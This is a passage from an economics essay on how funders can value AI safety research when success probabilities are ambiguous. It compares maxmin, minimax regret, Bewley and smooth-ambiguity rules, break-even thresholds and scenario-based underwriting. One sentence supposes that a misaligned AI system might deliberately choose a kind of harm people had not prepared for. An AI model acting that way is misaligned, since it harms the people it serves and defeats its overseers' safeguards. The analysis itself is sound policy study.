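Bewley added that people stick with what they are already doing unless an alternative is better under every probability. This explains a lot of ordinary caution, but it has a serious weakness as advice. A funder who refuses to start the programme costing 12 percent would also refuse to cancel it if a predecessor had already started it, even though the funder's beliefs and the remaining costs were the same in both cases. For AI, it also isn't clear what sticking with the present course means, because the systems change even when the funder does nothing.

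### Events nobody has thought of

Savage, Ellsberg and Bewley assume that people can list what might happen. Knight briefly mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King made such events central to their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people facing an important decision often don't know enough to describe the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities, and should begin by asking what is going on.

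One of Kay and King's examples is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Advisers gave Barack Obama estimates ranging from 30 to 95 percent that bin Laden was in the compound. Obama called it fifty-fifty, which Kay and King take to mean that he didn't know and had to decide anyway. They think the percentages disguised this uncertainty. But the raid was dangerous and made sense only if bin Laden was reasonably likely to be there, so Obama still needed a rough idea of the odds.

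The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in 2023 that regulators face Knightian uncertainty and that AI may be a case of it. In such cases, an agency knows that a technology could lead to several bad outcomes but doesn't know how likely each one is. Sunstein doesn't conclude that agencies should always guard against the worst outcome, because doing so can be expensive, prevent large benefits or create new dangers.

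*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It separates not knowing how likely a harm is from not knowing what the harm could be. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so only the probability is missing. With frontier AI, the harm may be something nobody has described, so there is no event to give a probability to. Analysts who rely on experience also tend to assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible.

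### From stories to numbers

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to shrink the set of events nobody has imagined:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. The story includes who did what, in what order, and ideally a point at which someone could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
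3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and starts another story.

The AI scenario is based on a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. In the AI version, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people.

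For each kind of event, the expected yearly loss is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. A catastrophe that would cost $500 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year adds $0.5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices each danger only with probability π. On average, that analyst misses

(1 − π) × frequency × damage

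If π is 0.2, the analyst misses $0.4 billion of the $0.5 billion.

This comparison measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, so it doesn't show that the method gives accurate answers. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random mistakes in the estimates of damage, but assume that these average to zero. They acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality unless the catastrophe happens. If all the underwriters thought an event was ten times as likely as it was, further rounds wouldn't reveal the mistake.

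The terrorism exercise is also weaker support than it first appears, because insurers had to estimate what the Atlanta bomb would cost them, not how likely it was. They have records of property values and medical bills that help them estimate the cost, but their records are little help in estimating how often an unprecedented attack will occur.

A single probability is also hard to use when an event is described in great detail. The chance that a bomb goes off at one street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is practically zero. An insurer needs the frequency of all similar attacks, and somebody has to decide which attacks are similar enough. This is Knight's problem of finding a class of cases, and Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details of a story matter.

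Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate offers some protection against alarming stories. A novelist can make almost any disaster feel likely, but an underwriter who didn't write the story can still judge it very improbable. This helps only if the underwriters are more sceptical. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which anxious underwriters exaggerate a danger so much that a regulator bans or delays a technology without good reason.

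Even a perfect set of scenarios would leave out those nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues exclude these from their estimate and warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may underestimate them. A misaligned AI system might also choose a kind of harm that people hadn't prepared for.

The remainder can be large enough to keep a funder from settling on a single valuation. Suppose the funder somehow knew that the total risk of catastrophe was 1 percent, and that the underwriters' scenarios explained 0.6 percentage points of it. The funder expects the programme to remove 0.1 of those 0.6 points, after allowing for the chance that it fails. The other 0.4 points come from unimagined events, and the programme might remove anything from none to all of that risk. The expected fall in total risk is then between 0.1 and 0.5 points, which is worth between 0.18 and 0.9 in utility.

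If the programme could make the unimagined dangers worse, for example by making developers overconfident, 0.18 wouldn't be a safe minimum either. The scenarios may still help show which steps in a disaster a technique would block. Using them this way requires less trust in the underwriters' numbers than a valuation does.

### Why name a number anyway?

People who defend single probabilities point out that the funder still has to decide whether to fund a programme. If the programme is worth its cost only when *p* is above 15 percent, a funder who turns it down acts as if *p* were lower. A funder who refuses to state a number still makes that judgment, but makes it harder for others to criticise.

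This is a good reason to make assumptions explicit, but one refusal shows only that the funder acted as if *p* were below 15 percent, not that they have an exact number in mind. If their other choices imply a *p* above 15 percent, Savage's theorem shows only that they have broken his rules.

A related argument is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose bets don't follow the laws of probability, by selling them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But people can avoid this without having a single probability. Suppose someone would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the programme succeeds, and would sell one for 35 cents or more. Someone who thought *p* was 0.2 would also accept each of these trades, so no combination of them can guarantee a loss.

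Ranges of probabilities cause more trouble when new information arrives. Suppose programme A has a well-documented 50 percent chance of success, while programme B's chance could be anything from 0 to 100 percent and doesn't depend on A's. A free report will reveal only whether the two programmes would have the same result. If they would, A's chance becomes B's original chance, and if they wouldn't, it becomes 100 percent minus that. Either way, A's chance goes from a known 50 percent to a range from 0 to 100 percent.

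A funder who pays only for programmes that are worthwhile at every probability in the range would fund A before reading the report and refuse to fund A afterwards, whatever its findings. They would therefore rather not read the report, and might even pay to avoid reading it. A funder who uses a single probability never has a reason to refuse free information of this kind.

The funder could avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to fund A whatever the report says. That plan still has a 50 percent chance of success. Governments bind themselves in similar ways when they sign long contracts. But after reading the report, the funder would have to carry out a decision they would no longer make. Reports that widen the range this much are also unusual, and a pilot study of A would normally narrow it.

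In Ellsberg's example with coloured balls, people can also reverse their choices over time. Someone chooses D, which pays on black or yellow, over C, which pays on red or yellow. A referee draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow and offers to exchange D for C. The ball must be red or black, and this person preferred betting on red to betting on black. They might pay a fee to switch, and would then have less money and hold the bet they first rejected.

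That is a real drawback, but consistency doesn't make a probability correct. A funder who assumed without evidence that *p* was 0.9 would never reverse themselves in this way and could still waste the entire budget. Funders have to weigh the risk of acting inconsistently against the risk of relying on a number that no evidence supports.

The most practical argument for probabilities is that some people are good at estimating them, even for events that have never happened. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which volunteers forecast hundreds of political and economic events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the most successful team. Its best forecasters were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time.

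A unique event can therefore still have a measurable probability. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) doesn't count the weather as unpredictable in Knight's sense, because forecasters arguably give well-calibrated probabilities for it even though it is chaotic. Knight himself saw that we can group one person's judgments, instead of similar events, to learn how far to trust that person in a particular field.

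But most of the tournament's questions had answers within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and organisers could find out who forecast well. A funder could hire the same people to predict whether a safety technique will pass a test next spring, but a good record on short-term politics is only weak evidence that they can judge whether the technique lowers the risk of catastrophe.

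### Where the method changes the decision

Whether a funder uses one probability or several can change a yes-or-no decision when defensible estimates of *p* fall on both sides of the break-even point, the probability at which a programme is just worth its cost. For example, an interpretability tool might cost 12 percent of a year's consumption and break even at about a 15 percent chance of success. One reviewer defends an estimate of 10 percent and another defends 25 percent. A funder who averages the two estimates gets 17.5 percent and buys the tool, but a funder who acts only if it is worthwhile on both estimates turns it down.

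When there is no track record to narrow the estimates, whether to use a single probability can matter even if everyone wants to go ahead. Suppose a team makes the first attempt to control systems more capable than people, at a cost of 1 percent of a year's consumption, and estimates of *p* run from 5 to 35 percent. The programme is worth funding at any of these estimates, but the most people should pay for it ranges from about 4 to 24 percent of a year's consumption, so the funder can't easily rank it against other programmes. If 40 similar programmes had finished and 8 had clearly succeeded, most people would put *p* near 20 percent.

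A programme is even harder to value when nobody can list its possible outcomes. One example is a plan to hand safety research over to AI agents that choose their own projects and change how later systems are built. The funder might give it a 20 percent chance of success, but the other 80 percent would cover everything from a harmless waste of money to dangers that no one has described. If the funder treated all of that as "no change", they would be putting a precise value on a programme they don't understand, and a better estimate of the chance of success wouldn't solve the problem.

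These difficulties don't arise for a programme to install a proven lock on the computers that store a dangerous AI model, if theft of the model is the only danger considered. Suppose testers have attacked hundreds of similar installations, and the lock stopped between 60 and 70 percent of the attacks. The lock costs 1 percent of a year's consumption. It either holds or fails, and if it holds, it halves the 1 percent risk in the worked example. People should be willing to pay 35 percent of a year's consumption if the chance that it holds is 60 percent, and 39 percent if the chance is 70 percent. Both amounts are far above the cost, so the funder can use 65 percent and buy the lock.

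## What do rules without a single probability recommend?

The lowest defensible estimate for much safety research is zero, compared with 60 percent for the lock. Suppose the funder in the worked example can say only that *p* is between 0 and 0.4, and won't say which values in that range are more likely. Certain success is still worth 0.9 in utility, so the programme's expected utility could be anywhere from 0 to 0.36.

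Economists have several rules for choosing with a range like this. Most of them replace the expected gain, 0.9*p*, with some other figure, *G*, and the option price then follows as before:

option price = *G* / (1 + *G*)

At the midpoint, 0.2, *G* is 0.18 and the option price is the familiar 0.153 of a year's consumption.

### Preparing for the worst

Gilboa and Schmeidler set out the best-known rule in 1989. For each action, the funder finds the lowest expected utility that any probability in the range would give, and then picks the action for which this lowest figure is highest. Economists call it maxmin expected utility. For the programme,

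*G* = 0.9 × lowest *p*

Under maxmin, the option price is 0 because the lowest *p* is 0. A funder who follows this rule would pay nothing for the research, even if the range ran from 0 to 0.99.

Maxmin does explain why the cautious funder wanted both alignment techniques but refused either one alone. Each technique alone loses 0.15 in its worst case, when AI systems learn in the way it can't handle. The pair gains 0.06 whichever way the systems learn.

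The whole valuation depends on the bottom of the range, which is usually the figure with the least evidence behind it. If nine reviewers put *p* between 0.2 and 0.4 and a tenth says the research can't work, the tenth reviewer's estimate of 0 determines the valuation. Raising the bottom from 0 to 0.05 increases the option price from zero to 4.3 percent of a year's consumption, but very few people could say how they would tell 0.05 from 0.

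### Giving the best case some weight

A less gloomy funder could use a weighted average of the worst and best cases, a rule that carries the name of the economist Leonid Hurwicz. With *w* as the weight on the worst case,

*G* = 0.9 × [*w* × lowest *p* + (1 − *w*) × highest *p*]

If *w* is 0.7, *G* is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, and the option price is 0.097, or about $5,500. The funder is acting as if *p* were 0.12. Setting *w* to 1 gives the same result as maxmin, while a more hopeful funder who sets *w* to 0.3 would pay 0.201.

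The weight of 0.7 describes how cautious the funder is, so no evidence about the research can show that it is right, and two equally well-informed funders could reasonably disagree about it. The rule also ignores everything between the two ends of the range. If most reviewers think *p* is about 0.05 and one enthusiast says 0.4, the option price stays at 0.097, as it would if most of them had said 0.35.

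*Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, a technical note on medical decisions, describes a related drawback, which is that the weighted rule doesn't include ordinary expected utility as a special case unless the range has shrunk to a single probability. The note also covers a repair that Gajdos and colleagues suggested in 2008, which replaces the best case with the average. With the same weight of 0.7 on the worst case, the option price is 0.051 if the average *p* is 0.2 and 0.013 if it is 0.05. The price then depends on what most reviewers think, but the funder needs an average, and therefore some view of which values are likely.

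### The decision you would regret least

Savage proposed a different kind of caution in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a choice gives you and what the best choice would have given you, had you known the truth. The funder works out the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option where it is smallest. This is minimax regret. Take a programme that costs 12 percent of a year's consumption, or 0.136 in utility:

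| Choice | Regret if *p* is 0 | Regret if *p* is 0.4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 0.136 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Don't fund | 0 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

So the funder goes ahead. With a utility cost of *k*, the funder risks a regret of *k* by funding and 0.36 − *k* by refusing. Funding is the better choice when *k* is below 0.18, which gives an option price of 0.153. The midpoint, 0.2, gave the same price, though the funder has never claimed that 0.2 is a likely value.

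The answer changes if the programme can come in any size. If both the cost and the benefit are proportional to the share *x* that gets funded, the largest regret is *kx* if the research is useless and (1 − *x*) × (0.36 − *k*) if it is as good as it could be. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*x* = 1 − *k*/0.36

The funder buys 62 percent of the programme costing 0.136. At a cost of 0.2, they would turn down the whole programme but buy 44 percent of it. Someone with a single probability would buy all of it or none. Buying part of a programme makes sense for a bundle of separate projects, where 44 percent of the money can pay for about 44 percent of the work, but not for a single technique that is useless until finished. Gan uses minimax regret where shares are possible, to choose a fixed rule for dividing an AI developer's computing power.

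One objection to the rule is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose, in the earlier example of two alignment techniques that each cost 0.15, that only one team is available, so the funder can back one technique at most. The first technique gains 0.21 if the assumption about how AI systems learn is true and loses 0.15 if it is false. The second loses 0.15 if the assumption is true and gains 0.21 if it is false.

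| Choice | Largest regret if only the first technique is on offer | Largest regret if both are on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Back the first technique | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Back the second technique | – | 0.36 |
| Back neither | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The funder backs the first technique when it is the only one on offer. If a second team submits an equally good proposal, the funder backs neither, because choosing the wrong one would now mean missing a gain as well as taking a loss. A rule is hard to defend if a good new proposal can cause an existing one to lose its grant.

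### Leaving things as they are

Under Bewley's rule, a funder changes course only if the change is better at every probability in the range. This rule produces no *G*. For any cost between 0 and 0.36, funding the programme is better than not funding it at *p* = 0.4 and worse at *p* = 0, so the funder can't rank the two options and keeps the status quo.

If nobody has started the programme, this rule gives an option price of zero, as maxmin does. If the programme is already running, the same funder would keep it going at a cost of up to 26 percent of a year's consumption, because stopping is better at every *p* only when the cost is higher than that. To give up a programme they already had for free, they would want at least 56 percent of a year's consumption. A person who accepted *p* = 0.2 would pay 15 percent to get the programme and want 22 percent to give it up, so most of the gap between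 zero and 56 percent comes from the rule.

In practice, the outcome then depends on whether, under its terms, a grant expires unless the funder renews it or continues until somebody cancels it.

### Keeping the odds but disliking the doubt

A funder may be willing to put odds on the different values of *p* and still dislike not knowing which is right. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth ambiguity model (2005) describes this attitude.

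The model treats doubt about *p* the way ordinary utility treats doubt about income. It takes the expected utility at each possible *p*, runs it through a second curve that flattens as utility rises, and averages the results. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2019), in *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*, use an exponential curve for one of their examples, because a single number, *a*, then describes how averse the person is at every level. For the programme it gives

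*G* = −(1/*a*) × ln(average of e^(−*a* × 0.9*p*))

Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, and *a* is 5. The two exponentials are 1 and 0.165, and their average is 0.583. The logarithm of that is −0.540, so *G* is 0.108 and the option price is about 0.098. Other levels of aversion give:

| Aversion *a* | Option price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 |
| 1 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.007 |

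When *a* is zero, the model reduces to expected utility, and as *a* grows without limit, it approaches maxmin. The price also depends on how likely each value of *p* is. If *p* were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, instead of either 0 or 0.4, the price at *a* = 5 would be 0.133.

The smooth model needs odds for each case, which the funder in this section doesn't have. A funder who had them could average the chances of success. The model suits someone who can defend an even chance for each case but still thinks it reasonable to pay less than the average would justify. People have argued since Ellsberg about whether that is reasonable. The number 5 also means nothing by itself. Funders could find their own value of *a* by asking which known chance of success they would accept in place of the uncertain one. Someone with *a* = 5 would accept a known 12 percent chance of success in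 place of one that is equally likely to be 0 or 40 percent.

The next table compares the rules. Its last column gives the most each funder would pay, in utility, for the earlier pilot study, which would reveal whether *p* is 0 or 0.4. The programme itself costs 0.2 in utility.

| Rule | *G* | Option price | Most they would pay for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability, *p* = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.153 | 0.08 |
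| Maxmin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hurwicz, 0.7 on the worst case | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Minimax regret | 0.18 | 0.153 | 0.16 |
| Bewley, programme not yet started | – | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth, *a* = 5, even odds | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.064 |

A funder who follows maxmin or Bewley's rule refuses the research because they know too little about it. They also won't pay for a pilot to learn more, because a bad result would leave them with only its cost. A funder who follows minimax regret pays twice as much for the pilot as one who averages over the possible chances of success, because skipping it could mean missing a gain of 0.16.

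### Doubt about the danger

So far the baseline risk has stayed at 1 percent. Doubt about the baseline can push a cautious funder in the opposite direction.

A doctor may be unsure whether a patient is ill or whether the treatment works. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) found in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* that a doctor who dislikes ambiguity is more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is in doubt, and less inclined when the treatment's effect is in doubt. Maxmin explains this by the worst case in each situation. If the diagnosis is in doubt, the worst case is that the patient is very likely to be ill, which is when treatment does the most good. If the treatment's effect is in doubt, the worst case is that the patient goes through it and stays ill.

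The worked example follows the same pattern. In each row of this table, the average baseline risk is 1 percent and the average *p* is 0.2, so a funder who uses these averages would pay 0.153 in every case.

| What is in doubt | Maxmin | Smooth, *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| *p* is 0 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Baseline risk is 0 or 2 percent | 0.265 | 0.265 |

In the last row, a maxmin funder compares the worst case with the programme to the worst case without it. Both have a baseline of 2 percent, where halving the risk does twice as much good as at 1 percent. At *a* = 5 the smooth model was only moderately cautious about *p*, but here it gives practically the same answer as maxmin because much more utility is at stake. Whether the research works makes a difference of 0.36, while a baseline of 2 percent instead of 0 lowers the person's utility by 3.6. A level of aversion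 that seems mild for one question can be close to maxmin for another, so a funder can't work out their *a* from small gambles and then apply it to extinction.

Usually both numbers are in doubt. Suppose the baseline risk may be as high as 10 percent, success would halve it, and *p* is at least 0.02. The worst case combines the highest baseline with the lowest *p*, and the gain there is

180 × 0.10 × ½ × 0.02 = 0.18

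The maxmin option price is therefore 0.153. A funder who assumes the worst about everything would pay exactly as much as one who is sure that the baseline is 1 percent and *p* is 0.2. Here are the maxmin prices for other limits:

| Lowest *p* | Baseline up to 1% | Baseline up to 5% | Baseline up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.184 | 0.310 |
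| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.310 | 0.474 |

The first row stays at zero however dangerous AI might be, so the result depends mainly on whether *p* has a positive lower bound. Describing the danger more vividly won't persuade a maxmin funder until someone shows that the research has at least a small chance of reducing it. Even a 1 in 50 chance then supports a large payment.

That also makes the rule easy to exploit in the other direction. With a lower bound of 0.02, persuading the funder that the baseline could be 75 percent raises the option price to 0.57. The argument reverses if the worst case includes harm. If the research might, on balance, have a 2 percent chance of raising the risk by half, then at a 10 percent baseline the funder would want an extra 22 percent of a year's consumption to accept it.

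The other rules are affected to very different degrees. This table assumes a baseline between 1 and 10 percent.

| Rule | Option price if *p* is 0 to 0.4 | Option price if *p* is 0.02 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0 | 0.153 |
| Hurwicz, 0.7 on the worst case | 0.097 | 0.190 |
| Minimax regret | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| Bewley, programme not yet started | 0 | 0.018 |

The lower bound hardly matters under minimax regret. The price is so high because the funder might miss a 40 percent chance of halving a 10 percent risk, which would be worth 3.6. Bewley's rule and maxmin now disagree as well. A maxmin funder evaluates the programme at the highest baseline, while Bewley's rule also requires it to be worth its cost if the baseline is only 1 percent, where a *p* of 0.02 is worth very little.

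### What ambiguity does to the value of a life

In *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, Treich (2010) found that if people dislike ambiguity, regulators have some reason, but not much, to use a higher value of a statistical life for poorly understood dangers.

In the standard model, the value of a statistical life is the utility a person would lose by dying, divided by the average utility of a dollar. If *q* is the risk of death, that average is

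(1 − *q*) × utility of a dollar if alive + *q* × utility of a dollar if dead

Money is usually worth less to people if they die, because they can only leave it to others. People who expect to die soon are therefore more willing to give up money, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect. Someone averse to ambiguity acts as if *q* were higher than their average estimate, so they will also pay more for safety.

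Ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life only slightly at ordinary levels of risk. If money has no value to a person after death, treating a 1 percent risk as a 10 percent one raises that value by only about 10 percent. Treich's numerical example also suggests that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large extra margin that environmental policy seems to build in for uncertain dangers.

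This is consistent with the tables above, where a baseline of 10 percent instead of 1 percent multiplied the gain by ten, because the programme there halves the risk and removes more when the baseline is higher. The value of a statistical life is the price of a reduction of fixed size, say 0.1 percentage points, and in the worked example such a reduction brings a gain of 0.18 at any baseline. So whether doubt about the danger of AI raises the value of safety research depends on whether the research removes a share of the risk or a fixed amount. A technique that protects against one particular failure might come closer to removing a fixed amount.

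Treich compared an ambiguous risk with a known one. Most real comparisons are between more and less ambiguity, since a new study narrows the range without closing it, and Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the result doesn't carry over. With an average risk of death of 50 percent, their example compares these two people:

- One thinks the risk is 30 or 70 percent, with equal chances.
- The other thinks it is 70 percent with a chance of one half, 40 percent with a chance of three eighths, and zero with a chance of one eighth.

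The second person's estimates have the same average and worst case as the first person's, but they are more spread out, with all the extra spread on the hopeful side. If both people are mildly averse to ambiguity, the second has the higher value of a statistical life, as Treich's result would suggest. If both are strongly averse, the first has the higher value.

Ambiguity prudence is a preference for having the doubt where the risk is low rather than where it is already high. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that more ambiguity raises the value of a statistical life as long as this preference isn't too strong. They add that some people like ambiguity, particularly when events are unlikely or losses are involved, and a fatal risk usually meets both conditions. The theory gives no general answer for people who like ambiguity and are also ambiguity-prudent.

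Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, consider dangers that leave people alive but poorer. Ambiguity aversion always raises what someone would pay to eliminate such a risk, because doing so also removes the uncertainty about how likely the loss is. But it can lower what they would pay to make the loss slightly less likely. An ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the possibility that the loss is probable, and if it happens, they will badly miss the money they spent on prevention. This is the reverse of the "dead anyway" effect. An AI disaster that killed everyone would fit Treich's case, and one that left survivors in a ruined economy would fit this one. Neither effect appears in the worked example, where people pay out of a year's consumption that they enjoy whatever happens later.

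Timing can also change the answer. When people pay for prevention some time before they learn the outcome, as they would for safety research, ambiguity aversion can raise their spending on it. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* derives plausible conditions under which this happens.

### Pessimism about the climate

Climate economists have worked with these rules for longer, and they have found that a cautious rule doesn't automatically favour action. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) describes a maxmin planner who expects the worst from warming and so finds doing nothing very unattractive. But the planner also expects the worst from the policy, and spending heavily on cutting emissions only to suffer nearly the same damage is even worse than doing nothing. The costs of cutting emissions are also immediate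 and fairly certain, while the benefits are distant and doubtful.

Advocates of the precautionary principle hold that when damage is harder to reverse than to prevent, people should lean towards prevention. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite the economist John Quiggin's complaint that the debate is confused because it has made little use of decision theory. A formal rule makes it easier to see that the principle addresses doubt about the danger but assumes that prevention will have some effect.

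That assumption is fair for the climate. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but hardly any climate scientist thinks it could be none, so cutting emissions has something like a positive lower bound on *p*. Safety research lacks an equally settled mechanism. A government that follows maxmin could therefore spend heavily on cutting emissions and refuse to fund alignment research without contradicting itself, even if it considered AI the greater danger.

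It is unclear whether governments want to be as cautious as maxmin requires. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report that Berger and Bosetti tested participants at the 2015 climate conference in Paris and found them averse to ambiguity on average. In Ivanov's experiment with games, 22 percent of the players were averse to ambiguity, 32 percent liked it and 46 percent were indifferent. A public programme that followed maxmin on behalf of people like Ivanov's players would be more cautious than most of them.

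### Money in a shared safe

Brañas-Garza and colleagues also tested how ambiguity affects payments for protection. In June 2021 they put 1,500 people, representative of the Spanish population, into groups of five. Each person had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. They could privately give up some of their money to improve the safe, and if the group gave enough in total, a theft became much less likely.

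Some participants knew that improving the safe would cost €5 or €10, with equal chances, and that the money would survive 9 times out of 10 with the improvement and 1 time out of 10 without it. Others knew the two possible costs but not their odds, or knew only that the improved safe would hold at least 8 times out of 10, or both.

Maxmin predicts larger contributions when the odds are vague:

| Total the group gives | Chance of keeping the money, known odds | Worst case, both vague |
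|---|---|---|
| Less than €5 | 10% | 0% |
| €5 to €9.99 | 50% | 0% |
| €10 or more | 90% | 80% |

If the others have given €8 and you expect the worst, keeping your last €2 means losing everything, so you give up nothing by contributing it. This is similar to the "dead anyway" effect.

People didn't behave this way. They gave about €2.75 on average when they knew the odds, and the averages in the three vaguer versions were within about 10 cents of that. The sample was large enough to rule out a change of more than about 30 cents. People who had shown a dislike of ambiguity in a separate task gave less when both the cost and the odds were vague, the opposite of what maxmin predicts.

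Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that policymakers needn't worry too much about ambiguity in problems like climate change. One possible explanation for their result is that most people have only a rough sense of the odds even when they know the exact numbers, so vague and precise odds feel much the same. The instructions also didn't mention that anything was unknown, so nothing prompted people to compare the vague bet with a clear one, a comparison that mattered in Fox and Tversky's experiments.

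There was also little room for ambiguity to have an effect. Contributions averaged €2.72 a person, or €13.60 a group, which is more than the improvement could cost. The researchers' model predicts that ambiguity won't matter if people care enough about the rest of their group, because they will then reach €10 anyway.

The most important detail for safety research is that participants were promised the improved safe would hold at least 8 times out of 10, so even the most pessimistic knew that enough money would buy real protection. A test closer to safety research would tell participants that the improvement works somewhere between 0 and 4 times out of 10. Maxmin then predicts that people will give nothing, while minimax regret predicts that many will still pay.

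## What can be decided without settling the probability?

When *p* could be anything from 0 to 0.4, the rules gave option prices from zero to 15 percent of a year's consumption. But a funder who already knows what a programme costs only needs to know whether *p* is high enough to justify that cost, and people with very different estimates of *p* may agree on the answer.

### The lowest probability that pays

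Break-even analysis starts with the cost and works back to the lowest *p* that justifies it. In the worked example, paying a share *g* of a year's consumption costs *g*/(1 − *g*) in utility, and certain success is worth 0.9, so

break-even *p* = *g* / [0.9 × (1 − *g*)]

A programme costing 1 percent of a year's consumption is worth funding if *p*, its chance of success, is above 0.0101/0.9, or about 1.1 percent. A panel that puts the chance at 1 in 5 and voters who put it at 1 in 20 should both want the programme, so nobody has to decide whose estimate to use. A maxmin funder would fund it too, provided they could rule out every value of *p* below 1.1 percent.

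The baseline risk and the share of it that success removes are also in doubt, and the break-even probability depends on both:

| Baseline risk | Share removed by success | Break-even *p* at a cost of 1% | Break-even *p* at a cost of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Half | 11% | Not worth it even at 100% |
| 1% | A tenth | 5.6% | 76% |
| 1% | Half | 1.1% | 15% |
| 10% | A tenth | 0.56% | 7.6% |
| 10% | Half | 0.11% | 1.5% |

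For a given cost, all the rows come from the same number, the expected fall in risk needed to justify the payment. At a cost of 1 percent, it is 0.0056 percentage points, or about 1 in 18,000. Funders can disagree about the baseline risk, the share removed and *p*, and still agree that the product of the three is larger than this number.

### How cheap does safety have to be?

Shulman and Thornley valued a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe at $646 billion. At that value, their $400 billion package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. The $10 billion for AI alone breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0016 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If the baseline risk were 1 percent and success would halve it, the AI spending would break even with a 1 in 320 chance of success.

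The thresholds rise if a lower value is placed on each life. Chevalier inferred a value of $0.75 million per life from asteroid spending. At that value, the whole package would have to lower the risk by 0.58 percentage points, and the AI portion by 0.015 percentage points.

We can also express the test as a price. A benefit of $646 billion for 0.1 points is about $65 billion for each basis point (0.01 percentage points), so research is worth funding if it removes a basis point of risk for less than that. Earlier sections contained several estimates of what a basis point costs:

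| Source of the estimate | Cost of removing one basis point |
|---|---|
| NunoSempere, cheap end | $1.8 million |
| NunoSempere, expensive end | $1.25 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package | $40 billion |
| Break-even | $65 billion |
| Jones's formula, baseline risk of 10% | $87 billion |
| Jones's formula, baseline risk of 1% | $870 billion |

Even at the expensive end of NunoSempere's range, reducing risk by a basis point costs about one-fiftieth of the break-even price of $65 billion. If research is only as productive as Jones assumes, it costs 13 times the break-even price when the baseline risk is 1 percent, and exceeds that price by much less when the baseline risk is 10 percent. None of these figures is a measurement, and a funder can't use the break-even price to decide which to believe. The price does narrow the disagreement, because a funder who doubts that the research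 is worth its cost has to believe that a basis point costs more than $65 billion.

A very low break-even threshold is less reassuring than it looks, because research can also raise the risk. When the threshold is close to zero, the decision depends on whether the research helps on balance, which break-even analysis doesn't show.

Passing the test also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money. The $10 billion would have to remove about 26 times as much risk to match GiveWell's charities as it would to break even.

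### What governments tell their analysts

Regulators use break-even analysis mainly for benefits they can't price. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of a water-quality rule that costs $105 million a year. Nobody has put a value on cleaner rivers, but the rule is worth its cost only if people value them at $105 million a year or more. Officials can discuss whether that is plausible.

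In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issues separate guidance for regulations (Circular A-4) and for government programmes (Circular A-94). A law requiring developers to test their models would fall under the first and a federal research programme under the second. The office replaced both circulars in 2023, but the Trump administration has since brought back the old ones. Following an executive order (White House, 2025), the office reinstated the September 2003 version of A-4 in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. That April, the office's director restored the October 1992 text of A-94, keeping only one recent appendix (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

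The office strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values for regulations when they can't quantify everything, but it treats these values as one aid among several. Some legal scholars would go further and let the break-even test settle most such cases. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* recommends cost-benefit analysis for any formal economic assessment of programmes. It encourages outside researchers who receive federal grants to follow it but doesn't require them to.

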